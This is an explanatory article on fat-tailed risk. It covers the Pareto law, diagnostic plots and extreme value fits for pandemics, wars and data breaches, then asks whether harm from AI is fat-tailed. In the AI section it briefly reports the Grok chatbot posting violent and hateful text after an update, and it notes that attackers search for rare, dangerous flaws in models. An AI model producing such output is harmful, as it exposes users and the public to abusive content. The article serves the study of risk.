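# Tail events, black swans and fat-tailed risks in AI: how to estimate rare catastrophes and plan for them

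## What tail events, fat tails and black swans are

A tail event is an outcome far from the usual range of a quantity, such as a man 272 centimetres tall, a flood that tops every levee, or a fire that burns a whole valley. The name comes from the graph of a distribution, which thins out towards its ends. For some quantities, these outcomes hardly affect the total. The tallest man in the world, for example, adds almost nothing to the average height of his city. For other quantities, a few extreme cases make up most of the total, so a study of only the usual cases leaves most of it out.

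Advanced AI might be a hazard of either kind. AI systems fail every day, and nearly all the failures are small, such as a wrong answer or a broken program. A few possible failures are enormous, like giving a user working instructions for a biological weapon. If failures like that account for most of the expected harm, a good record over millions of ordinary uses is weak evidence of safety, and the usual averages and error bars will mislead people who rely on them.

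"Tail event", "fat tail" and "black swan" mean different things, though writers on risk often use them to mean much the same thing. A tail event is a single outcome, while a fat tail is a property of a whole distribution. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls only roughly as a power of that size, so very large events account for a significant share of the total. A black swan is a highly consequential event to which someone's model assigned zero or almost zero probability.

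Tail events, fat tails and black swans can each exist without the others. The man of 272 centimetres was a tail event, but height has a thin tail, and the tallest adult on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. City sizes have a fat tail, but geographers know this, so a very large city is not a black swan to them. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts the ratio between the populations of the largest and smallest American towns at 150,000 or more.

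### The survival function and the Pareto law

The survival function, P(X > x), gives the probability that a quantity X exceeds a value x. Tails differ in how fast this probability falls as x grows. In a thin tail, it falls exponentially or faster. The normal distribution, the bell curve that fits human heights fairly well, has thin tails. About 1 value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 31,600 lies more than four above it, so doubling the distance makes such values about 720 times rarer. Doubling it again, to eight, makes them about 50 billion times rarer still.

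The simplest fat tail is the Pareto law. Vilfredo Pareto, an economist, plotted the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded each level, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) recounts, and the law has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x at or above m.

Here m is the smallest value the law covers, and α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives an example with an index of 2, where each doubling divides the probability by four. If 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 has more than $8 million. A lower index means a fatter tail. At an index of 1, each doubling only halves the probability.

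Real data usually follow a power law only above some threshold, so the index describes only the tail. Newman and many physicists report the exponent of the density (the curve whose area gives probabilities) instead of the exponent of the survival function, which makes their number larger by one, so Newman's 2.30 for American cities is a tail index of 1.30.

Some skewed quantities have tails between thin and fat. A lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has a tail that falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. The tail behaves like a thin one when the spread is small, but in practice it can be mistaken for a very fat one when the spread is large.

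### How much of the total the largest events hold

The Pareto law gives a short formula for concentration. Suppose someone ranks events by size and takes the largest fraction q. These are the events above a threshold t for which (m/t)^α = q, so t = m × q^(−1/α). In a Pareto law with an index above 1, the average of all events above any threshold is α/(α−1) times that threshold, and the overall mean is α/(α−1) times m. The share of the total is q times the first average divided by the second. The common factor cancels, leaving

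share of the largest fraction q = q^(1−1/α).

Under the 80/20 rule, the top fifth of events accounts for four fifths of the total. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the density exponent that produces this split as about 2.16, which is a tail index of 1.16. At that index, the top 1% of events accounts for 0.01^0.138, or about 53%, of the total. Under an exponential law, a standard thin-tailed comparison, the top fraction q of events accounts for q × (1 − ln q) of the total, so the top 1% accounts for about 6%.

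| Law | Top 20% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 4.6% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, index 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Exponential | 52% | 5.6% | 0.1% |

In the row for an index of 3, the top 1% holds less than it would under an exponential law, and the Pareto share exceeds the exponential one only much further out in the tail. A fat tail with a high index can therefore look thin in any sample of ordinary size, so calling a distribution "fat-tailed" is not very informative without giving the index.

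### Why a sample average can mislead

The mean of a Pareto law is finite only if the index is above 1, and the variance only if it is above 2. Newman's fitted exponents imply an index of about 0.8 for both solar flares and the intensity of wars, so the fitted distributions have infinite means. Any list of real wars still has a finite average, but under such a distribution the average never settles as the list grows. Another sample of the same size can have a very different average, and larger samples tend to have higher ones. No war can kill more people than exist, so the true mean is finite. Taleb argues that limits like this lie so far beyond the data that, for practical purposes, we should treat such quantities as having no limit.

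When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the sample average converges to it very slowly. The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution is typically around n^(1/α) times the minimum, so that single draw adds roughly n^(1/α − 1) times the minimum to the average. At α = 1.16 the exponent is only −0.138, so this contribution barely shrinks as data accumulate. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 million times as much data, compared with 100 times as much when the variance is finite.

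Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to get an average as stable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. It takes 737 for a distribution with one long tail and a tail index of 1.5. At an index of 1.25 it takes about 1.9 million, and for an 80/20 tail it takes around 10^11, which is far more than the number of wars or financial crises on record.

The error also tends to be an underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind when estimating harms. At an index of 1.16, the mean is 7.25 times the minimum, while the median is only 1.8 times the minimum, and about nine events in ten fall below the mean. A short record will usually lack the rare events that pull the mean up, so its average will usually be too low.

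### What makes a tail fat and what keeps it thin

Taleb imagines picking two people at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. A huge total most likely comes from several unusual contributions if the quantity is thin-tailed, and from a single one if it is fat-tailed.

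The difference lies in how the harm builds up. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can rarely attack many people at once, and one attack doesn't make the next one larger. The yearly toll is a sum of small, separate harms, so the worst few attacks account for little of it, and anyone can guess the order of magnitude of the next attack. A fire spreads from tree to tree and can grow enormously, so the worst few fires may account for most of the area lost, and a guess about the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Contagious disease works like fire, since a neighbour's infection raises one's own risk.

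Growth by multiplication can produce an exact Pareto law, through a mechanism that Newman credits to Reed and Hughes. If a fire grows exponentially at rate g and has a constant chance s per hour of being stopped by rain or a firebreak, it must last ln(x)/g hours to exceed x times its starting size. The chance of lasting that long is e^(−s × ln(x)/g), which equals x^(−s/g), so the tail index is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. With growth of 10% an hour and a stopping rate of 12%, the index is 1.2 and the top 1% of fires burns 46% of the total. People can sometimes change the shape of a tail. If firefighters double the stopping rate, for example, the index rises to 2.4 and the top 1% of fires burns only 7% of the total.

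Power laws can also arise when something spreads through connections. Suppose each square of a grid holds a tree with some fixed probability, and fire passes only between adjacent trees. When fewer than about 59% of the squares hold trees, a spark burns a small cluster and the fire goes out. Well above that density, nearly the whole forest is one cluster. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law. In Drossel and Schwabl's model, which Newman also describes, trees regrow and lightning burns them off, and this cycle keeps returning the forest to the threshold without outside tuning.

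The area burned by actual fires is about as concentrated as these models suggest. Strauss, Bednar and Mees (1989), in *Do one percent of the forest fires cause ninety-nine percent of the damage?*, found that the largest 1% of fires burned 80% to 96% of the area, depending on the region of the western United States. *Statistical analysis of large wildfires* reports that 1.4% of fires accounted for about 94% of the US Forest Service's firefighting costs from 1980 to 2002. According to UCAR's *Why only a few wildfires become extreme*, one reason so few fires get that far is that wind, terrain, dry vegetation and ignition all have to line up, sometimes for only a few days.

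Even so, Newman lists American wildfires among the quantities that do not follow a clean power law. Their sizes span six orders of magnitude, but the largest may be rarer than a power law predicts, as one would expect given that a fire can't outgrow its forest. When a few of the largest events account for most of the total, there is good reason to suspect a fat tail, but the tail may still have an upper limit.

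Combining hazards does not help much either. The sum of many thin-tailed harms and one fat-tailed harm has a fat tail, with the same tail index as the fat-tailed harm.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarize a tail with one number. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in that worst 1%.

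Two hypothetical hazards each cost $1 million per event on average. Losses from the first follow an exponential distribution, which gives a value at risk of $4.6 million and an expected shortfall of $5.6 million. Losses from the second follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.16, which gives a value at risk of $7.3 million and an expected shortfall of $53 million. The Pareto hazard is about one and a half times as bad by value at risk but more than nine times as bad by expected shortfall, because value at risk measures only where the worst cases begin, not how large their losses get.

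The problem persists at higher thresholds. Under an exponential law, the ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises, so someone who knows that a loss has passed a very high threshold also knows roughly how big it is. Under a Pareto law, the ratio stays at α/(α−1), here 7.25, however high the threshold. As Taleb puts it, there is no typical large deviation. When α is 1 or below, the expected shortfall is infinite, which makes it hard to base a decision on.

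### Black swans

Europeans used "black swan" to mean something impossible until Dutch sailors saw the birds in Australia in 1697. Taleb uses the phrase for events that have large consequences and fall outside what an observer can expect and model. The same event can therefore be a black swan for one observer and not for another. A turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, and the attacks of September 11 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

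Taleb insists that the black swan idea is "not about fat tails", although fat tails make black swans worse. A rare and consequential event that the observer's statistical model allows for is a grey swan. A market crash can therefore be a grey swan to an analyst who uses a power law and a black swan to one who uses a bell curve. Taleb refused to call COVID-19 a black swan because he considered a pandemic inevitable.

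AI researchers often use "black swan" more loosely than Taleb does. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, defines a black swan as "a rare but catastrophic failure" and gives the example of a user who tricks a model into helping with bioweapons. By Taleb's definition, that is a grey swan for anyone who has written it down and given it a serious probability. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, complain that the field has no comprehensive definition. They argue that black swans can arise even in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely events are and how much they matter. Their account, like Taleb's, depends on the observer. But they want a mathematical definition that would let algorithms correct the misperception, whereas Taleb thinks an objective model of black swans is impossible and would defeat the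 purpose.

Taleb's narrower sense of "black swan" is more useful for planning because it separates failures that better statistics can help estimate from those that nobody has thought to count. Planners can start by testing whether a few events account for most of the harm. They can then estimate how likely the worst events are, correct that estimate for its probable errors, decide what risk to accept, and prepare for the failures that the estimate left out.

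## Testing whether a few events account for most of the harm

Pandemics have a much longer record than AI failures, so they are better for learning how to diagnose a fat tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The mean death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. By the figures in the paper's table, the Black Death alone accounts for 39% of the roughly 351 million deaths, and the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu together account for 74%.

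A few events caused most of the recorded harm. It is harder to tell whether another 2,500 years would look the same, and how likely we are to see a pandemic worse than any so far. Cirillo and Taleb used several diagnostic plots, then fitted a distribution to the largest epidemics.

### The diagnostic plots

The maximum-to-sum plot shows the largest value so far divided by the sum of all values so far, as data accumulate. If the mean is finite, this ratio must eventually approach zero, because even the largest event becomes small relative to the growing total. The same ratio for squared values tests whether the variance is finite. With 72 draws from an exponential distribution, the first ratio would typically be about 7%. For the epidemics, it ends at 39%, and the ratio for squared values ends at 68%. Cirillo and Taleb interpret their plot as a sign that even the mean is infinite.

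But the ratio can take a very long time to approach zero, even when the mean is finite. A log-normal distribution with a wide spread has a finite mean, yet it can easily produce a ratio of 39% in 72 observations. The ratio also depends heavily on whether the worst event has happened yet. Without the Black Death, it would have fallen to 29% by 2020, and an analyst might have thought it was approaching zero.

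The log-log survival plot shows the fraction of events that exceed each size, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A Pareto law gives log P = α log m − α log x, a straight line with slope −α, while a thin tail bends downwards. The epidemics fall roughly on a line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) warns that a straight line is necessary for a power law but far from sufficient. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions, and all three samples looked roughly straight.

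Estimating the tail index from a fitted line can also give badly wrong results. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5. Straight lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave 0.39 and 0.19, with small error bars that did not reflect the size of the error. An analyst who trusted either number would have reported an infinite mean for a quantity whose mean is finite. Lines fitted to the survival curve were much more accurate, giving 1.48 and 1.49.

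The mean excess plot shows how far events above a threshold u exceed it on average:

e(u) = average of (X − u) over events with X > u.

For an exponential law, e(u) is the same at every threshold. For a Pareto law with an index above 1, it equals u/(α−1), so it rises in a straight line. For the epidemics it rises steeply, as the table below shows. The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point there averages only a few events, and Cirillo and Taleb left out the last three points. A log-normal law also produces a nearly straight rising curve. If the index is 1 or below, the true mean excess is infinite, so the height of the curve partly reflects the number of events in the sample.

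The Hill estimator gives a number for the index. It takes the n events above a threshold u and averages the logarithm of each event's size divided by u:

1/α ≈ average of ln(X/u).

The standard error of α is about α/√n. The figures in this table follow from Cirillo and Taleb's list of death tolls.

| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics above it | Mean excess | Hill estimate of α (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
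| 100,000 | 30 | 11.6 million | 0.36 (0.07) |
| 1 million | 14 | 23.4 million | 0.48 (0.13) |
| 10 million | 5 | 51.4 million | 0.63 (0.28) |

All three estimates are below 1, which points to an infinite mean. But they rise with the threshold, as they would if the tail got thinner further out. The last row has only five epidemics, too few to tell whether that rise is real.

Analysts usually plot the Hill estimate against the threshold and look for a flat stretch, which relies heavily on visual judgment. Clauset and colleagues instead pick the threshold that brings the fitted curve closest to the observed one. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 observations in the tail. They suggest using at least 50 observations to estimate the index.

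### Fitting a law above a threshold

Extreme value theory offers a more flexible fit. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. The chance that an event already above the threshold u exceeds it by more than y is

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

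Here β is the scale and ξ is the shape, which equals 1/α for a fat tail. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative shape gives a tail with an upper limit. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more. Unlike the simple Pareto law behind the Hill estimator, this distribution doesn't have to follow a power law right from the threshold.

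Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. They estimated a shape parameter of 1.62 (standard error 0.52), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62, and a scale parameter of about 1.17 million. The fit implies that 19% of epidemics above the threshold should kill more than 10 million people and 5% should kill more than 100 million. This is close to the record, in which five of the 25 epidemics (20%) killed more than 10 million and one (4%) killed more than 100 million.

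The finding of an infinite mean is weaker than it sounds. The estimated shape parameter is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the threshold for an infinite mean, and Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might show that the mean is finite. The evidence for an infinite variance is stronger, with the estimate a little over two standard errors above that threshold, and an infinite variance is enough to make the sample average untrustworthy.

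Old death tolls are rough guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb also refitted the law to 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20%. The fitted shape parameter stayed above 1 every time. Randomly deleting between one and seven epidemics didn't change the conclusion either.

### A toll that cannot exceed the world's population

The death toll of a pandemic, like that of a war, has an upper limit H. Cirillo and Taleb set it at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020. The largest toll on record is less than 2% of that, so the data contain no sign of the limit, and a curve fitted to them will extend beyond it.

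Their solution is to fit the curve to transformed data, which they call the dual distribution. With L as the lowest toll considered, each toll Y becomes

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation barely changes ordinary values. The Black Death's toll of 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million, but a toll of half the world's population would become 5.3 billion, and as Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity. Z can therefore be modelled with an unbounded distribution. Cirillo and Taleb fitted one, then reversed the transformation and calculated the mean of Y, which is finite. They call it the shadow mean because a sample average does not reveal it.

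The reported shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics are included, using the shadow mean raises the overall average from 4.9 million to 7 million.

The 20.1 million looks too low for the law they fitted. With the scale of 1.17 million, their formula gives about 57 million. They used a smaller scale that already accounts for the fact that only 35% of epidemics pass the threshold, which cuts the result to roughly 35% of that. If so, 20 million is closer to the mean of all 72 epidemics than to the mean of the worst 25.

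Either way, the estimate is very uncertain. With the scale fixed, lowering the shape by one standard error reduces the 57 million to about 14 million, and raising it by one standard error increases it to about 147 million. Nearly 90% of the 57 million comes from pandemics deadlier than the Black Death, none of which appear in the data. The method is still better than the sample average, which in effect gives those pandemics a probability of zero.

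### Power law or log-normal

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, cut off below a minimum, to the same 72 epidemics. A log-normal tail is thinner than a power law's and not quite fat. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) concludes that the historical record does not contain enough evidence for a fat tail, though it acknowledges that a power law is the more cautious choice for managing risk.

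It is often hard to tell a power law from a log-normal law. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. They first tested whether a power law was plausible by comparing its misfit to the data with its misfit to simulated data drawn from a power law. Seven data sets failed. They then compared how likely the data were under a power law and under other distributions. They could rule out a log-normal law for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads. The data on wars and terrorist attacks were compatible with both laws. With 100 observations or fewer, the first test could not reject a power law for data that came from an exponential distribution.

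They also point out that two laws can be indistinguishable within the data and still give enormously different answers beyond it. For pandemics the difference seems to be modest. A log-normal law can match Cirillo and Taleb's fit at 200,000, 10 million and 100 million deaths. Under that law, about 0.9% of epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths would go on to kill more than a billion people, compared with 1.1% under Cirillo and Taleb's fit, so a log-normal law with such a wide spread gives planners little reassurance.

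The choice of records probably matters more. Cirillo and Taleb's table lists 11 epidemics between 429 BC and 1353, and another 11 between 2008 and 2020. Chroniclers must have missed many of the smaller ancient outbreaks. Missing outbreaks below the threshold don't affect the fit, but missing epidemics that killed hundreds of thousands would make the tail look fatter than it is. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* also objects to pooling medieval plagues with modern outbreaks, which mixes different distributions.

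*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) uses only recent data. It estimates a tail index of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.08, for 168 epidemics since 1960 that each killed more than 300 people. That puts the mean on the border between finite and infinite, and the tail is much thinner than one with an index of 0.62. But 55 years is too short a period to say much about an event that happens once in several centuries.

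### Deaths in war

In the earlier *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Above 25,000 casualties, the shape parameter was 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, so the evidence for an infinite mean is much stronger here. When they scaled every toll up to the modern world population, the shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 casualties was 36.9 million, about twice the sample average.

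The historical data are as unreliable as those for pandemics. Estimates of 13 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high, because they came from tax censuses and the rebellion may have reduced the number of officials doing the counting. Historians also group separate campaigns under a single name, such as the Mongol invasions, so some of the largest conflicts in the data may not have been single events. Cirillo and Taleb refitted the law to 100,000 resampled versions of the data, and the shape fell to 1 or below in less than 0.5% of them. Resampling accounts for random gaps and errors, but not for a consistent tendency to group old wars together.

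*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) avoided much of this by using only wars between states over the last two centuries. Clauset's later account of the analysis, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports a tail index of 0.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. A power law easily passed the plausibility test. So two studies with different periods, definitions and sources both put the index well below 1.

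The result bears on the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars since 1945. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The peace would have to last about another century before it became statistically convincing evidence that the risk had fallen. If the risk really is constant, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any given century. The risk may still have changed, but when the tail is this fat, several decades with few large wars are not enough to tell.

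When statistical tests can't distinguish between two laws, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman advise looking for a mechanism. For wars, a plausible mechanism is growth by multiplication, as in a spreading fire. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) divides each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, using conflicts from 1946 to 2008. The most common result was no change, partly because the data set often spreads a total evenly over several years. But tenfold and even hundredfold jumps also occurred, about as often as equally large drops. Simulated wars without such jumps never got big enough to match history. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further, which would explain why the worst wars between states are so much larger than the worst civil wars.

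### Cyber losses

Computer security is closer to AI, and its losses have a similar pattern. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal records between 2000 and 2008. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million records. For incidents above 70,000 records, they found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable as the number of incidents rose sharply.

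With a tail index below 1, total losses grow more than proportionally with time, even if incidents arrive at a constant rate, because a longer period gives more chances for a giant one. At an index of 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7. People watching that total could easily conclude that security was getting worse when the underlying risk had not changed.

The number of records stolen in a breach can have an infinite mean even if the financial loss has a finite one. Chong, Linders and colleagues (2023), in *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance*, cite work that found finite expected cyber losses. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power c, the tail index for cost is α/c, where α is the tail index for records. With α = 0.7 and a cost that grows as the square root of the number of records, the index for cost is 1.4, which is above 1,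 so the mean is finite. A tail index therefore applies only to a particular measure of harm, which should be reported with it.

Large cyber catastrophes are too rare to fit a distribution to directly, with one data set listing 24 in 30 years. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) therefore studied smaller events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. The period's four known catastrophes, each costing about $1 billion or more, all ranked among the ten events with the most victims. A single power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the victim counts, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare.

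Henderson and colleagues extend that line to estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once every 206 years and cost perhaps $200 billion. They think insurers could manage this. But the 206 years is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes the danger look smaller. If half the refits gave 10 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 205 years, but the average yearly chance would be about 1 in 20. On average, a log-normal distribution fitted the data slightly but not significantly better, and it would make the giant event rarer.

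### Dragon kings

Henderson and colleagues assume that small and catastrophic events follow the same law. Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the identity-theft study, has long argued that the very largest events often don't. He calls these events dragon kings. They are bigger than the power law for the rest would predict, because a different mechanism produces them. The "king" refers to monarchs, whose fortunes can lie far above the curve that describes their subjects' wealth. Fire suppression illustrates how this might happen. If crews put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until one fire gets too big to stop, and nobody could have predicted that fire from the record of small ones.

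*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents evidence from six systems but says there is no single method for identifying dragon kings. One approach is to take logarithms, which turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, and test whether the largest values lie too far from the others. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) reports clear evidence in many systems but says that scarce data make the field "very delicate and difficult". *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls the evidence inconclusive in several cases and notes that researchers still disagree about earthquakes.

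The worst pandemic and the worst war don't need a special explanation. Cirillo and Taleb's fit predicts about 1.2 epidemics above 100 million deaths, and Clauset's predicts about 0.8 wars as deadly as the Second World War. There was one of each. Extrapolating from smaller events can also overestimate how often the largest ones occur. For nearly a dozen of the 24 data sets they studied, including forest fires and earthquakes, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found that a power law with a cut-off fitted better, which makes the largest events rarer than a pure power law would predict. Small failures are a guide to large ones only if both come about in the same way. The largest events are too few to test this, so it has to be argued from how the system works.

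## Judging whether AI harm is fat-tailed

The tests used on epidemics, wars and data breaches need a list of events and the size of each one, such as the number of deaths, dollars lost or records stolen. Several public collections list thousands of AI incidents, but they mostly record size as a count of news stories or an annotator's severity rating, and neither is an adequate substitute for the amount of harm.

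### What the incident data can show

Some of the best records of AI harm cover self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents between 2014 and early 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The ratings put 33 at negligible, 39 at minor, three at substantial and none at severe. The 96% in the bottom two categories are weak evidence that self-driving is a mild hazard, because the ratings measure impact on national security. Even known fatal crashes, such as the one involving an Uber test car in 2018, did not count as severe.

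News coverage also distorts the counts. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report their collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the database showed a rise in risk because press coverage had jumped.

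One AI data set has a published power law, but it describes how unevenly the press covers AI failures, not how much harm they do. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the exponent of the density, as is usual, the tail index is about 1.5. Even for press coverage, the far end of the tail is doubtful, because the software may have split up the biggest stories. It searched for matches among only the 150 most similar reports on each of two measures, and the largest incident has 151 reports.

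The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity directly. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 of its incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are at level 1 and 10 are at level 5. The levels are ordinal, so level 5 is worse than level 4 by an unknown amount. The ten level 5 incidents would together cause about a seventh as much harm as the 1,166 level 1 incidents if each level meant twice the harm of the one below, but 86 times as much if each level meant ten times the harm. The ratings are consistent with either case, so nobody can estimate a tail index from them.

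Giudici and colleagues also calculate concentration indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. Environmental harm has the highest values because nearly all its ratings are low, so these values don't indicate a fat tail.

Some harms never reach these collections. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the databases define an incident as a single event, so damage that builds up over years is unlikely to appear. Serious single events can also be missing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives two examples from 2026 of the risk of underreporting: the RubyGems incident in May and a breach, a month later, of a health portal run by Australia's government.

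### Why a record without catastrophes is weak evidence

Suppose small AI incidents cost $1 billion a year, and each year there is also a 2% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $21 billion a year, and the catastrophe accounts for 95% of it. But there is a 92% chance that no catastrophe happens in four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release. Someone who averaged the losses over those four years would most likely estimate $1 billion a year, 1/21 of the expected cost.

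Four years without a disaster barely help distinguish this hazard from one that never produces catastrophes. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of the dangerous one only from 50% to 48%.

The record also comes from older systems, which were less capable and had less access to money and infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. If so, AI could be getting safer for the typical user while its tail gets worse. Because there is so little data, researchers often ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked 272 of them.

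### The structural argument

Many people who work on AI safety assume that AI harm is fat-tailed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), for example, bases a code of research practice on that assumption. The assumption may be right, but there are no loss data to fit, so the support for it comes from how AI systems are built and used.

A formula from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) helps to sort the arguments:

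expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

An action's blast radius is how much it can reach, measured in accounts, systems or dollars. If harmful actions become more frequent but are otherwise the same, the average harm per year rises and the tail index stays the same. The tail gets fatter only if something makes a few events much larger than the rest. For example, if the damage per victim is limited and the number of victims has a fat tail, total harm has a fat tail with the same index.

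**Copying.** Developers run the same model for millions of users. Suppose 10 million people use a model every day, and each has a one-in-a-million daily chance of a harmful failure. If the failures are independent, there are about ten a day and hardly ever more than 30. If they all come from one shared flaw, nobody is harmed on almost every day, but on one day in a million all 10 million users are. Both cases average ten failures a day, so copying moves harm into the tail without raising the average. A true power law would also need flaws of many different sizes.

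A common-cause failure of this kind happened in July 2025, when an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual text for hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses the episode to show how quickly an untested change can reach the public. The episode also shows a limit on the damage, because the company could withdraw the faulty version for everyone at once.

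When many firms build on the same few models, one flaw or outage can hit all of them. This fattens the tail because the size of an event then depends on how many customers the provider has. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where Henderson and colleagues found a very fat tail in victim counts from cyber insurance claims. A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, and different models often make the same mistakes, so there is little reason to expect AI failures to be better contained than ordinary software failures.

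An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often with no human review between them. If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, that is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. This growth is slightly slower than proportional, although *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which uses the same formula, describes it as faster. Longer unsupervised runs make harmful actions more frequent, which raises the average harm but doesn't change the shape of the tail.

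Interaction between agents can make harm fat-tailed. Suppose each error causes an average of R further errors in other agents. As long as R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) errors, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As R approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a power law with a tail index of 0.5. Faster cascades leave people less time to step in. The case for cascades among AI agents still rests more on this reasoning than on recorded losses, and the value of R in real deployments is unknown.

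**Attackers.** Malicious actors are the largest category in the MIT tracker, accounting for 567 of its 1,498 incidents. Li and colleagues also found that malicious use was common among 499 incidents involving generative AI. Attackers fatten the tail because they search for dangerous flaws that ordinary users might encounter once in a billion prompts, then choose the targets where those flaws will do the most damage. Capable attackers fatten it further by deleting logs and racing the people making repairs, which makes recovery harder when the damage is greatest. But much recorded misuse is fraud and impersonation, which adds many moderate losses and mainly raises the average.

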